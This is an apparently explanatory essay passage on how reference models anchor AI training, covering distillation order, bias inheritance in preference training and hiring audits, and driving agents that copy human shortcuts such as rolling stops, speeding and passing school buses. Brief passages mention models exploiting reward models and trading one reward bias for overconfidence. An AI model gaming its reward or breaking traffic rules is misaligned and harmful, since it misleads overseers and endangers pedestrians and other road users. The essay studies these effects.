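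In the paper's example, distillation caused the damage before alignment began. Models were scored by average log-probability, where higher is better. Coverage of the true distribution fell from −2.01 to −2.96, and the score for landing on the target fell from −34.8 to −51.5. The score for producing plausible points stayed at −2.27, so a developer who checked only whether the small model's output looked sensible would have missed the damage.

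Cha and Cho then ran both pipelines 20 times at each setting, using DPO, GRPO and PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT used. Aligning first earned higher rewards and hit the target more accurately in nearly every setting. Its results were usually more consistent too, except when DPO used a fixed set of pairs. Longer training did not help the other pipeline, whose reward levelled off early. With β at 1 or more, that pipeline sometimes covered the true distribution better, but only by spreading probability indiscriminately, and it missed the target.

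The second test used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The 1.7-billion-parameter version stood in for the true distribution. Cha and Cho sampled ten million texts from it, all starting with the word "The", and trained a 360-million-parameter model on them to serve as the high-recall reference. They then distilled that model into a 135-million-parameter one, the low-recall reference. A second 135-million-parameter model, distilled to favour typical text much more strongly, defined the target, and the reward depended on the probability that model assigned to an answer. With β at 0.7 and three runs per method, aligning before distilling again gave higher reward and better target scores under both PPO and DPO. Even before it was distilled, the aligned 360-million-parameter model did better on both measures than the other pipeline's final model. Under DPO, distilling first gave marginally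 better coverage.

The experiments support the advice to align before distilling better than they support the explanation for it. In both experiments, the high-recall reference was also the larger model, and training started from the reference. Size, starting point and anchor changed together, so any of the three could explain some of the difference. The language-model target was also typical text, almost the opposite of a rare behaviour, so only the cluster experiment tests whether an anchor blocks something the reference has nearly lost. Cha and Cho point out that their models are small, their reward is free of noise and their prompt is a single word.

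The trap does follow from the odds rule, though, and we can use the rule to calculate how deep it is. Suppose only one answer in a hundred from the reference admits uncertainty when it should, and the rest bluff. For the trained model to admit uncertainty more often than not, the reward for doing so has to exceed the reward for bluffing by 4.6β. Making a 99% bad norm the less common choice requires the same gap, because adding a rare good behaviour and removing its common bad alternative are the same change. If distillation then cuts the good answer from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the necessary gap doubles to 9.2β. This is a serious obstacle under a strong anchor, but at the low anchor strengths common in RLHF it is a small fraction of a point of reward, and the scarcity of good answers to reward is probably the bigger problem.

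Distillation suppresses rare behaviour, whether good or bad. In the cluster experiment, Cha and Cho sharpened the larger model by raising each cluster's weight to the power 1.25 (the value given in the paper's appendix) and rescaling. The same operation would take a habit that the larger model shows 80% of the time to 85%, and one that it shows 5% of the time to 2.5%. So a distilled reference strengthens the incumbents' common bad habits and suppresses their unusual ones. A high-recall reference keeps rare good behaviour available for training to reinforce, but it also keeps rare bad behaviour.

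### References copied from demonstrations

Developers of robots and other physical agents often build a reference policy by fitting a neural network to recorded expert behaviour. The network then has to give a reference action in every state the agent reaches, including states that no expert visited. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that the fitted networks became almost completely certain in these unfamiliar states. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the spread of the network's predicted actions was small along the experts' recorded paths and fell to nearly zero elsewhere. A sensible reference would be uncertain in unfamiliar states, which would make the anchor weak there.

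This happens because the usual fitting method adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which doesn't require accurate uncertainty about states outside the recordings. If a policy's actions follow a bell curve, the pull towards the reference's average action is proportional to the distance from it divided by the square of the spread, so a tenfold drop in the spread makes the pull a hundred times stronger. The anchor is then strongest where the reference has the least evidence behind it, which causes the unstable training described earlier.

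A minimum spread would stop the penalty from exploding, but according to the paper, the penalty would still pull the agent towards a poor guess. A different kind of model, a Gaussian process, did work. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded data, and agents anchored to it clearly outperformed earlier methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

The result about the spread does not apply directly to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens, but it does matter for driving and pricing agents. For example, a pricing agent might be anchored to a network fitted to the two bakeries' records, in which the cost of a loaf was always about £1. If the cost of flour triples, the network may concentrate nearly all its probability around a price that neither bakery ever charged in such conditions. The agent would then inherit an accident of curve fitting that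 an audit of the bakeries' past conduct would not reveal.

### References that move

The original PPO limited how far each update could move the policy from its previous version. RLHF added a penalty for diverging from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which stays fixed throughout training. Some developers have since returned to a moving reference, which they periodically replace with the current model.

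In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for doing so. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible answer. They then construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average, and train it with REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. Average reward rises steadily, but at first only because the model shifts towards merely decent answers. Meanwhile, the probability of the best answer falls until it is exponentially small, and recovery can take exponentially many steps.

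A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this loss of coverage. The penalty has to be weak to let the model get close to the best policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the loss only after most of the coverage has gone. Huang and colleagues propose anchoring the model strongly to a reference that the developer keeps resetting to the latest model. Each round then makes a small, safe improvement, and these accumulate. In their simulation, with a reset every 100 steps, coverage kept improving and training finished much sooner. The proof of failure uses a problem built to cause it, so it is an open question how often this happens in large language models.

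Under the odds rule, if each round between resets reaches its optimum, it multiplies a bad norm's odds by the same factor, so *n* rounds have the same result as one round with an anchor *n* times weaker. A norm at 80% that earns β less reward than the alternative falls to 60% after one round, 35% after two, 17% after three and 7% after four. When the rewards differ, enough resets remove the incumbents' influence, but this helps only if the reward penalises the norm. A 5% norm that earns β more than the alternative rises to 13%, then 28%, then 51%. If both earn the same reward, the norm keeps the share it had in the first reference, however many resets follow.

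As a compromise, some developers penalise distance from both the starting model and the current model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to using a single reference in which each answer's probability is a weighted geometric average of its probabilities under the two models. If the starting model follows a norm 80% of the time, the current model follows it 20% of the time, and the two are weighted equally, the single reference follows it 50% of the time.

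The same mathematics applies to references from different sources. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that using a single reference is still standard, and that the experiments it reviews on blending references in RLHF used at most two. A geometric average is pulled towards the more extreme model. If one reference follows a norm 80% of the time and another follows it 1% of the time, an equal geometric blend would follow it about 17% of the time, compared with about 40% for an ordinary average. A second reference that almost never shows a habit could therefore suppress it effectively, whether the habit is good or bad.

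### Which recent recipes keep the penalty

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes KL penalties as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, but adds that few experiments have tested how their details affect the finished model. Huang and colleagues find little consistency, even among the leading open models, in basic choices such as which objective to optimise.

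Several training recipes, including CatalyticMLLM's, keep a fixed reference. The experiments in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) penalise mathematics and code models for moving away from their frozen starting versions, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.04. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains on rankings of several answers and lowers the penalty's weight to zero by the end of training, so the penalty steadies only the early stages. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has no separate reference in its from-scratch experiments and instead penalises distance from the version of the model that generated the latest batch of answers.

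Others drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the model and its reference did not both fit in the memory of the two H100 processors available. The main training runs in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omit it too. Both projects reward answers that a program can check. Such a program is harder to fool than a reward model, so there is less need for a penalty to stop the model from exploiting the reward. Removing the penalty can, however, make training unstable.

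Training without a reference policy still starts from a model shaped by people's text and examples, so habits that the reward ignores can survive.

Most of these are small research projects, and they show the range of practice better than what the largest laboratories do. Among bigger developers, DeepSeek resets its reference during training, according to Huang and colleagues, who also list a recipe called ProRL as doing this and describe the method behind Moonshot's Kimi models as doing it implicitly.

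*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest generation, describes a further change. The company first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier models. It used to follow this with a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but for V4 it instead distilled more than ten specialists into one final model. The final model writes answers, and training minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. The specialist relevant to each task is meant to have the most influence.

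At this stage, the final model is trained only to match the specialist models, with no reward term, so if it matches them perfectly it also keeps all their bad habits. The specialists are the anchor here, and their behaviour already reflects web text, example answers and whatever their own rewards encouraged.

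## Do anchored models keep the social biases of their reference?

They tend to keep them where the reward is indifferent, but the reward can also add a much larger bias of its own. In preference training the reward comes from raters, the people or models who compare answers. Taking logarithms of the odds rule separates the two routes:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

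The first term on the right is the reference's bias and the second is the raters'. A researcher can measure the reference's contribution by changing the reference while keeping the same comparisons, and the raters' contribution by changing how biased the raters are while keeping the same reference. Comparing a pretrained model with its finished version gives only the total.

The routes partly overlap, because a reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one on each base, using the same comparisons. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based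 model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. So a reward can carry a bias from pretraining even if no rater holds it.

### Same raters, different reference

The closest test of the reference's contribution is *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024). It studied two DPO versions of each of four older pretrained models. Both versions were trained on the same comparisons, but one used the pretrained model as the reference and the other used the SFT model. The models continued 90,000 prompts in which a named person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier flagged continuations that showed negative regard for the person. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, minus the percentage for men and women.

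| Model | Pretrained | SFT | DPO, pretrained reference | DPO, SFT reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All four models ended with a gap about 4 to 8 points larger when the reference was the SFT model than when it was the pretrained model. The choice of reference mattered, but the final gap didn't simply match the reference's. The two Pythia 2.8B references had almost the same gap, yet their results were 3.8 points apart. With the pretrained reference, Llama 13B's gap more than doubled, so something in the comparisons or the training must have added to it. As in Cha and Cho's experiments, the starting point changed along with the reference, so the design can't separate their effects.

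### Same reference, biased raters

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, isolated the raters' contribution by starting from a reference with almost no bias. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed most of them with first names that earlier discrimination studies had used as markers of gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators, each with a planted preference for or against women's names and Black-coded names, then voted on the pairs, with four annotators per pair. In pairs where the answers differed only in the name, the answer signed with a woman's name won about 72% of the votes, and the one signed with a Black-coded name won about 67%.

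Ordinary DPO turned these moderate preferences into near-certainties. In a model with half a billion parameters, the probability of women's names at the signature rose from 0.50 to 0.96, and that of Black-coded names rose from 0.52 to 0.99. The odds rule explains the exaggeration, since β was 0.1 and dividing by it multiplies the raters' preference by ten. At the exact optimum, women's names would have had a probability of about 0.9999.

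Their correction, bias-adjusted DPO, adds a number θ for each annotator, which measures how far that annotator tilts towards answers with a particular attribute. If *m* is the margin inside the ordinary DPO loss, −ln σ(*m*), the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m + \theta_k d)$$

where *k* is the annotator and *d* is 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Training fits θ and the model together. A vote that agrees with the annotator's tilt then teaches the model less, because the tilt already explains part of it, and a vote against the tilt teaches it more. After training, the developer discards the θs.

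A simpler version with a single θ per attribute, shared by all annotators, removed nearly as much bias as the individual version:

| Probability of name at signature | Women's names, 0.5B | Black-coded names, 0.5B | Women's names, 8B | Black-coded names, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.521 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO, shared θ | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.492 | 0.555 |
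| Share of DPO's shift removed | 89% | 81% | 95% | 93% |

A separate model scored the answers with the signatures removed, and its scores showed no loss of quality. The correction did worst on race in the smaller model. A third of the annotators leaned against Black-coded names, so the votes partly cancelled out and the shared θ was too small.

The simulated annotators voted exactly as the method assumes, so this was an easy test. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. The attributes they studied in it were length and formatting, because they knew of no public dataset that combines identified annotators with markers of gender or race. Ordinary DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in the small model and 68 in the larger one, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the whole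 increase would not necessarily be right.

Biased preference labels also affect the advice models give. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people who differed only in name and pronouns. They altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice, fitted reward models to the labels, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers without a KL penalty. With conventional reward models, stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as more labels were altered. Film recommendations also became more stereotyped, even though they weren't part of the training.

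The bias hardly rose when the reward was a weighted sum of 89 separately scored behaviours. One of these was treating people differently because of their demographic group, but none of the scores recorded which group benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

### The reference's own tilt remains

You can't tell from votes alone whether all annotators share a bias or the attribute deserves its reward. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising every annotator's bias term θ by the same amount, and lowering the model's own preference for the attribute to match, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. So something besides the votes has to determine how often the trained model shows the attribute. In their experiments, the reference determined it, because training started from the reference with every θ at zero, and θ absorbed most of the shared preference before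 the model did.

Removing the raters' bias therefore returns a model to the reference's own bias. The 8B reference used women's names at a rate of 0.465, and the corrected model used them at 0.49. Both rates are close to parity (0.50), but the corrected model came closer only because the correction missed 5% of the raters' bias. A perfect correction would have left the rate at 0.465. By the same logic, if a reference signed with men's names 80% of the time, a model anchored to it would still do so after the raters' bias was removed.

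To reach a different rate, the developer has to choose a target. By the odds rule, the necessary change in reward is β times the target rate's log-odds minus the current rate's. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the small model that ordinary DPO had biased. They made it the new reference and trained it on its own answers under swapped names, with no raters. The calculated change brought the two rates down only to 0.74 and 0.75, because training stopped short. After they increased the change in reward to compensate, the rates averaged 0.50 for women's names and 0.47 for Black-coded names over three runs. Many other attributes, such as length, lack the obvious fair rate that names have.

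### Correcting one bias can feed another

Bias-adjusted DPO removes only the biases that the developer declares. In a single run, Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race. Black-coded names stayed at 0.99, and the correction removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names instead of 89%. The model had concentrated its signatures on the names of Black women, so the undeclared racial bias kept most of the gender bias in place.

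*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome, in which correcting one bias strengthens another. Reward models tend to favour several superficial features at once, such as length and a confident tone. If a developer penalises one, training can still raise the score through the others. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a KL penalty, with and without a length penalty. At the highest length penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the length penalty, both stayed at their original levels. The experiment did not measure social bias, but the same substitution could occur between any features that are correlated in the reward.

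Whether a correction works can depend on the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that have the same reward, correction and β but different reference policies. The correction works cleanly in one case, works but shifts a second bias in another, replaces one bias with another without raising true reward in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The reference matters because it helps determine which answers become more likely when the reward changes.

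Scores on a fixed set of test answers are identical in all four cases, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. The construction shows that this can happen, but not how often. Still, none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule it out. Doing so would require measuring both the targeted bias and other biases in the trained model's own answers.

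### Hiring decisions before and after training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of résumés for 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Comparing ten pretrained models with their finished versions shows the effect of everything that happens after pretraining.

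That training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These increases start from a low base. They imply that the pretrained models chose women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men, and the finished models about 13% more often. The advantage for Black candidates rose from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates rose from about 3% to 8%.

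The pretrained models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, so their small biases partly reflect nearly random choices. Training increased that weight by 235–352%. Relative to qualifications, gender and race mattered somewhat more after training and disability mattered less, although disability's absolute effect grew.

The finished models differ from human employers, who in field experiments give Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer. Wang and colleagues did not separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training, so their results can't show whether the change came through the reference or the raters. But they found that in the safety examples used for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, texts arguing for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender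 and 40% rarer than for race. If that imbalance affects the model's behaviour, the effect is already present in the fine-tuned model before preference training begins.

Other audits agree on the direction of the bias but not on the effect of training. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired job applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. On race, the newer models showed no gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points, whereas the older bias had favoured white applicants. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) asked Llama models to recommend jobs and found much less gender and country bias in the instruction-tuned versions than in the pretrained ones. That study compared the range of jobs suggested to different groups, while Wang and colleagues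 measured who wins a direct contest, so a model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second.

### When biased deciders produce the opposite bias

Biased incumbents do not always produce an equally biased model, even when nobody corrects for the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the result depends on what the model learns to predict. Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, have identical records, and productivity in each group is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A manager can judge productivity at interview, but the records don't include the interview. The manager hires anyone above 50 from group A and, out of prejudice, only those above 70 from group B.

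| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, from hired people only | 75 | 85 | B |
| The manager's decision | 50% hired | 30% hired | A |
| Productivity, counting rejected people as zero | 37.5 | 25.5 | A |

In the first row, only the strongest members of group B clear the higher bar and enter the data, so the model overrates the whole group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that the more biased the manager is, the more the model favours group B. The other two rows show bias inheritance. Rambachan and Roth confirmed all three patterns in simulations based on police searches in New York, where they varied the officers' bias by deleting some of the recorded searches.

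The bias reverses only if outcomes exist just for the people the decider selected, the decider acted partly on information missing from the data, and the recorded outcomes are accurate. If a prejudiced supervisor also marks down group B's productivity, the bias may not reverse. If the model can't use group membership, the effect can go in either direction. A reversed bias is still unfair, since both groups in the example have the same true average of 50.

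A KL penalty towards recorded decisions directly imitates them, so on its own it passes on their bias. But if the agent's reward comes from selected outcomes, the reward favours group B while the reference favours group A. Suppose each point of predicted productivity is worth 0.01 of reward, so that hiring from group B earns 0.1 more than hiring from group A. By the odds rule, an agent anchored to the manager then hires both groups at the same rate when β is about 0.12. It still favours group A if β is larger, and favours group B if β is smaller.

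This could matter for agents that screen borrowers or job applicants, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant and employers see performance only from the people they hire. But it poorly explains the racial gap in the language models' hiring choices, because preference training uses raters' judgements of answers, not the later performance of selected applicants. A rater's prejudice therefore affects the label directly.

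## Do agents anchored to people copy their unsafe shortcuts?

The odds rule predicts that an agent will take a shortcut as often as the incumbents did whenever the reward doesn't depend on it. This is harder to confirm in a real product, because engineers sometimes program the same shortcut deliberately, and software can break a rule for reasons unrelated to human behaviour. A shortcut is probably inherited if it was common among the incumbents, the reward didn't depend on it, and it becomes rarer when developers filter it out of the reference data.

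Filtering provides the strongest evidence. Suppose recorded drivers roll through a stop sign 80% of the time, and a developer deletes nine in ten of the rolling stops from the data. The reference's rate drops to 29%, and so does the retrained agent's if the reward doesn't distinguish rolling through from stopping. If engineers programmed the rolling stop, the agent's rate doesn't change. It's better to compare odds than percentages. If the reward favours rolling through by 3β, the odds still fall tenfold, but the rate drops only from 99% to 89%, which can look like weak evidence of inheritance.

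### Anchored drivers in simulation

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers with a method called Human-Regularized PPO. They used nine-second traffic scenes recorded by cars from the self-driving company Waymo, with 200 scenes for training and 10,000 for testing. They first fitted a reference policy to 30 minutes of recorded driving. Then they trained an agent by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the scene.

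A car earned one point for getting within two metres of the place where its recorded counterpart ended up, and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed any car that hit another or left the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky deliberately left road rules and safe distances out of the reward, because they wanted the agent to pick these up from the anchor. Training minimised

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

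where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. They tried nine values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2, and 0.06 worked best. That number is a share of the loss and not an amount of reward, so it can't go straight into the odds rule. The KL divergence also runs in the reversed direction, so it penalises the agent for neglecting things that people do.

The table gives results on the training scenes. In the last two columns, the agent controls one car while the others replay their recorded human paths.

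| Policy | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recorded drivers | Collided, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 14% | 52% | 12% |
| PPO without an anchor | 93% | 4% | 73% | 24% |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 93% | 3% | 84% | 10% |

The anchor made little difference when the agent drove among copies of itself. In ten repeat runs on 50 scenes, the anchored agents collided slightly more often than the unanchored ones (5.0% against 3.3%). But among recorded human drivers, the anchor cut collisions by more than half. The gap was widest where paths crossed. There the unanchored agent collided 40–65% of the time, while the anchored agent's collision rate was only about 5 to 8 points higher than among copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the anchored agent kept more distance from other cars and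 drove more like the people, which helped it anticipate them.

This is good evidence that anchoring helps agents fit in with people. On the unseen scenes, the anchored agent collided with recorded drivers 15% of the time, compared with 27% without the anchor. The pure imitation agent collided about as often as the anchored one but reached its goal far less often (44% compared with 76%). The recorded drivers can't brake or swerve, so all these collision rates are probably higher than they would be among real people.

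Cornelisse and Vinitsky did not measure whether the agent copied people's violations. They counted goals, collisions and departures from the road, and measured how closely the agent followed the human paths, speeds and controls. The anchor reduced the average distance from the human paths by about 60% and the average speed error from 5.07 to 1.82. An agent that copied a recorded driver's speeding exactly would have a speed error of zero.

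They do report that the agent corrected some bad actions in its reference. Replaying the human actions took more than 12% of cars off the road, but the anchored agents left it only 2–4% of the time. However, most of these bad actions seem to come from converting the recorded driving into the limited set of steering and acceleration commands available to the agents, rather than from the drivers' habits. None of the sensor-carrying cars left the road when the simulator moved them along their recorded positions, but 9% did when it replayed their driving through those commands. Leaving the road also forfeited the point for reaching the goal, so the reward penalised it. The result fits what the odds rule predicts for a habit that the reward penalises, but the off-road rate still rose as the anchor got stronger.

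A test for inherited violations would also need different data. The reference learned only from the sensor-carrying Waymo car in each scene, because that car's recorded positions were the most accurate. Waymo's cars may well obey the law more carefully than the traffic around them.

### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

Tesla's recall of its rolling-stop feature looks at first like a machine copying a human vice. The feature appeared in October 2020 in a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the cause. Tesla had designed the software to do this when seven conditions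 held:

- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The behaviour was programmed, with a menu option and a numerical threshold, so filtering the driving data would not have removed it, though its designers may have had human habits in mind. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature on 53,822 vehicles through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

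The next generation of the software is a much better candidate for inheritance. In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive with version 12, which learned from videos of human driving. Musk said that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's autopilot software, then cited company data showing that only 0.5% of people fully stop.

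If that figure is right, the odds of a rolling stop among drivers are 199 to 1. An anchored agent would make full stops more than half the time only if the reward gap in their favour exceeded about 5.3β. Musk described version 12 as mimicking drivers and did not mention a reward, so the closest case is an agent that only imitates. Such an agent would make rolling stops as often as drivers do, whether or not they are lawful.

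It is less clear whether the habit became less common when the data changed. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops and that Tesla had artificially trained the system to make them. Tesla has since collected nearly two million miles of driving by trained operators in Europe, which it calls Golden Manual data and uses to train the model. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, reports tests on fixed routes in six cities between June and November 2025. The car passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, which was the second-lowest pass rate among 24 kinds of test but far above 0.5%.

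A pass meant only that the safety driver did not need to intervene, for safety or to prevent a violation, so a very slow roll might have counted as a pass. Failures could also include cases where the car never noticed the sign. Tesla changed much else between the two dates, so the improvement can't be credited to better demonstrations alone. Still, of the shortcuts in commercial driving systems discussed here, the learned rolling stop is the strongest candidate for an inherited one.

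### Keeping up with speeding traffic

European regulators have been arguing over a more common bad habit, speeding. Tesla describes the core of FSD as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and seeks an exemption so that the car can exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. To support its request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments from European test drives when the car was over the limit and had other traffic nearby. After excluding slow traffic, it found that in 98% of the remaining 680 cases the car was travelling at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it.

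The sample contained only instances of speeding, so the analysis can't show how often the car speeds. It shows that the car's speeding resembles people's, which we would also expect if the car had inherited the norm from them.

But some of this speeding comes from the settings. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, says that a driver could let the system exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, except on motorways, where it could not go above Finland's maximum of 120 km/h. The car adapted its speed to the situation rather than constantly driving at the higher speed, as it would with cruise control. So the speeding could have at least two sources, the maximum speed that Tesla and the driver choose and the speed that the software picks within it. The agency's specialist, Jukka Juhola, said that speeding is very common in Finland and might become very common with the system as well.

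Evidence from road use has strengthened opposition to Tesla's Full Self-Driving. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that, in tests by a Belgian road-safety group, the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the rollout as it then stood, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council calls on the EU to reject two of the speed functions.

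*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved changes Tesla had requested in November 2026, including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the EU vote. A smaller margin limits speeding whatever its source, so it won't show whether the network learned to speed from people. To find out, Tesla would have to retrain the network on drivers who kept to the limit and compare the two versions under the same margin.

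### Can obeying the rules cause collisions?

According to Traficom, Tesla defends the speed margin partly on the grounds that signs can be misread and partly on the grounds that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. A stronger version of the argument is that strict obedience causes collisions. For example, a car that comes to a full stop at a stop sign could be rear-ended if the driver behind expects it to roll through.

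Cornelisse and Vinitsky's experiment supports part of this, since agents that drove unlike people hit recorded drivers more than twice as often as anchored agents did. But the unanchored agents weren't obeying traffic law either, because their reward didn't include it. The experiment is evidence that predictable driving prevents collisions, and a car can be predictable without speeding.

Tesla's crash statistics don't show whether FSD is safer when it obeys the speed limit or exceeds it, because they compare FSD with human drivers. In North America, cars using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. Tesla could help answer the speed question by publishing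 collision rates from before and after the cut from 50% to 10%.

Speeding to match the traffic may be safer for a single car, but only while everyone else keeps speeding. If most cars chose their speed by copying the median, nothing would bring the median down. Pedestrians and cyclists are often the people most at risk from fast traffic in a 30 km/h zone, and they gain little from a smoother flow of cars. This makes speeding a bad norm, unlike driving on the left.

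### School buses and red lights

Both people and automated cars take the shortcut of passing a stopped school bus, but imitation is not among the known causes in the automated cars. US states generally require drivers to wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In an early Waymo case that NHTSA investigated, a driverless car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the extended arms and near students getting off.

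In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between the cars' design, which had them avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and a software release that August, which changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars treated themselves as blocking a bus and moved off to clear its way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and had updated every affected car by 17 November.

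The problem continued, and the cause of a later case is easy to mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students on the morning of 12 January 2026. Three human-driven cars passed the bus, and the Waymo car queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another human-driven car went past. The assistant wrongly answered "No", the Waymo car drove on, and the car behind it followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the violation was common among people there, but the Waymo car passed because a person gave it false information.

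Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents came after the update. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The regulator has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so imitation could still have contributed to some of them.

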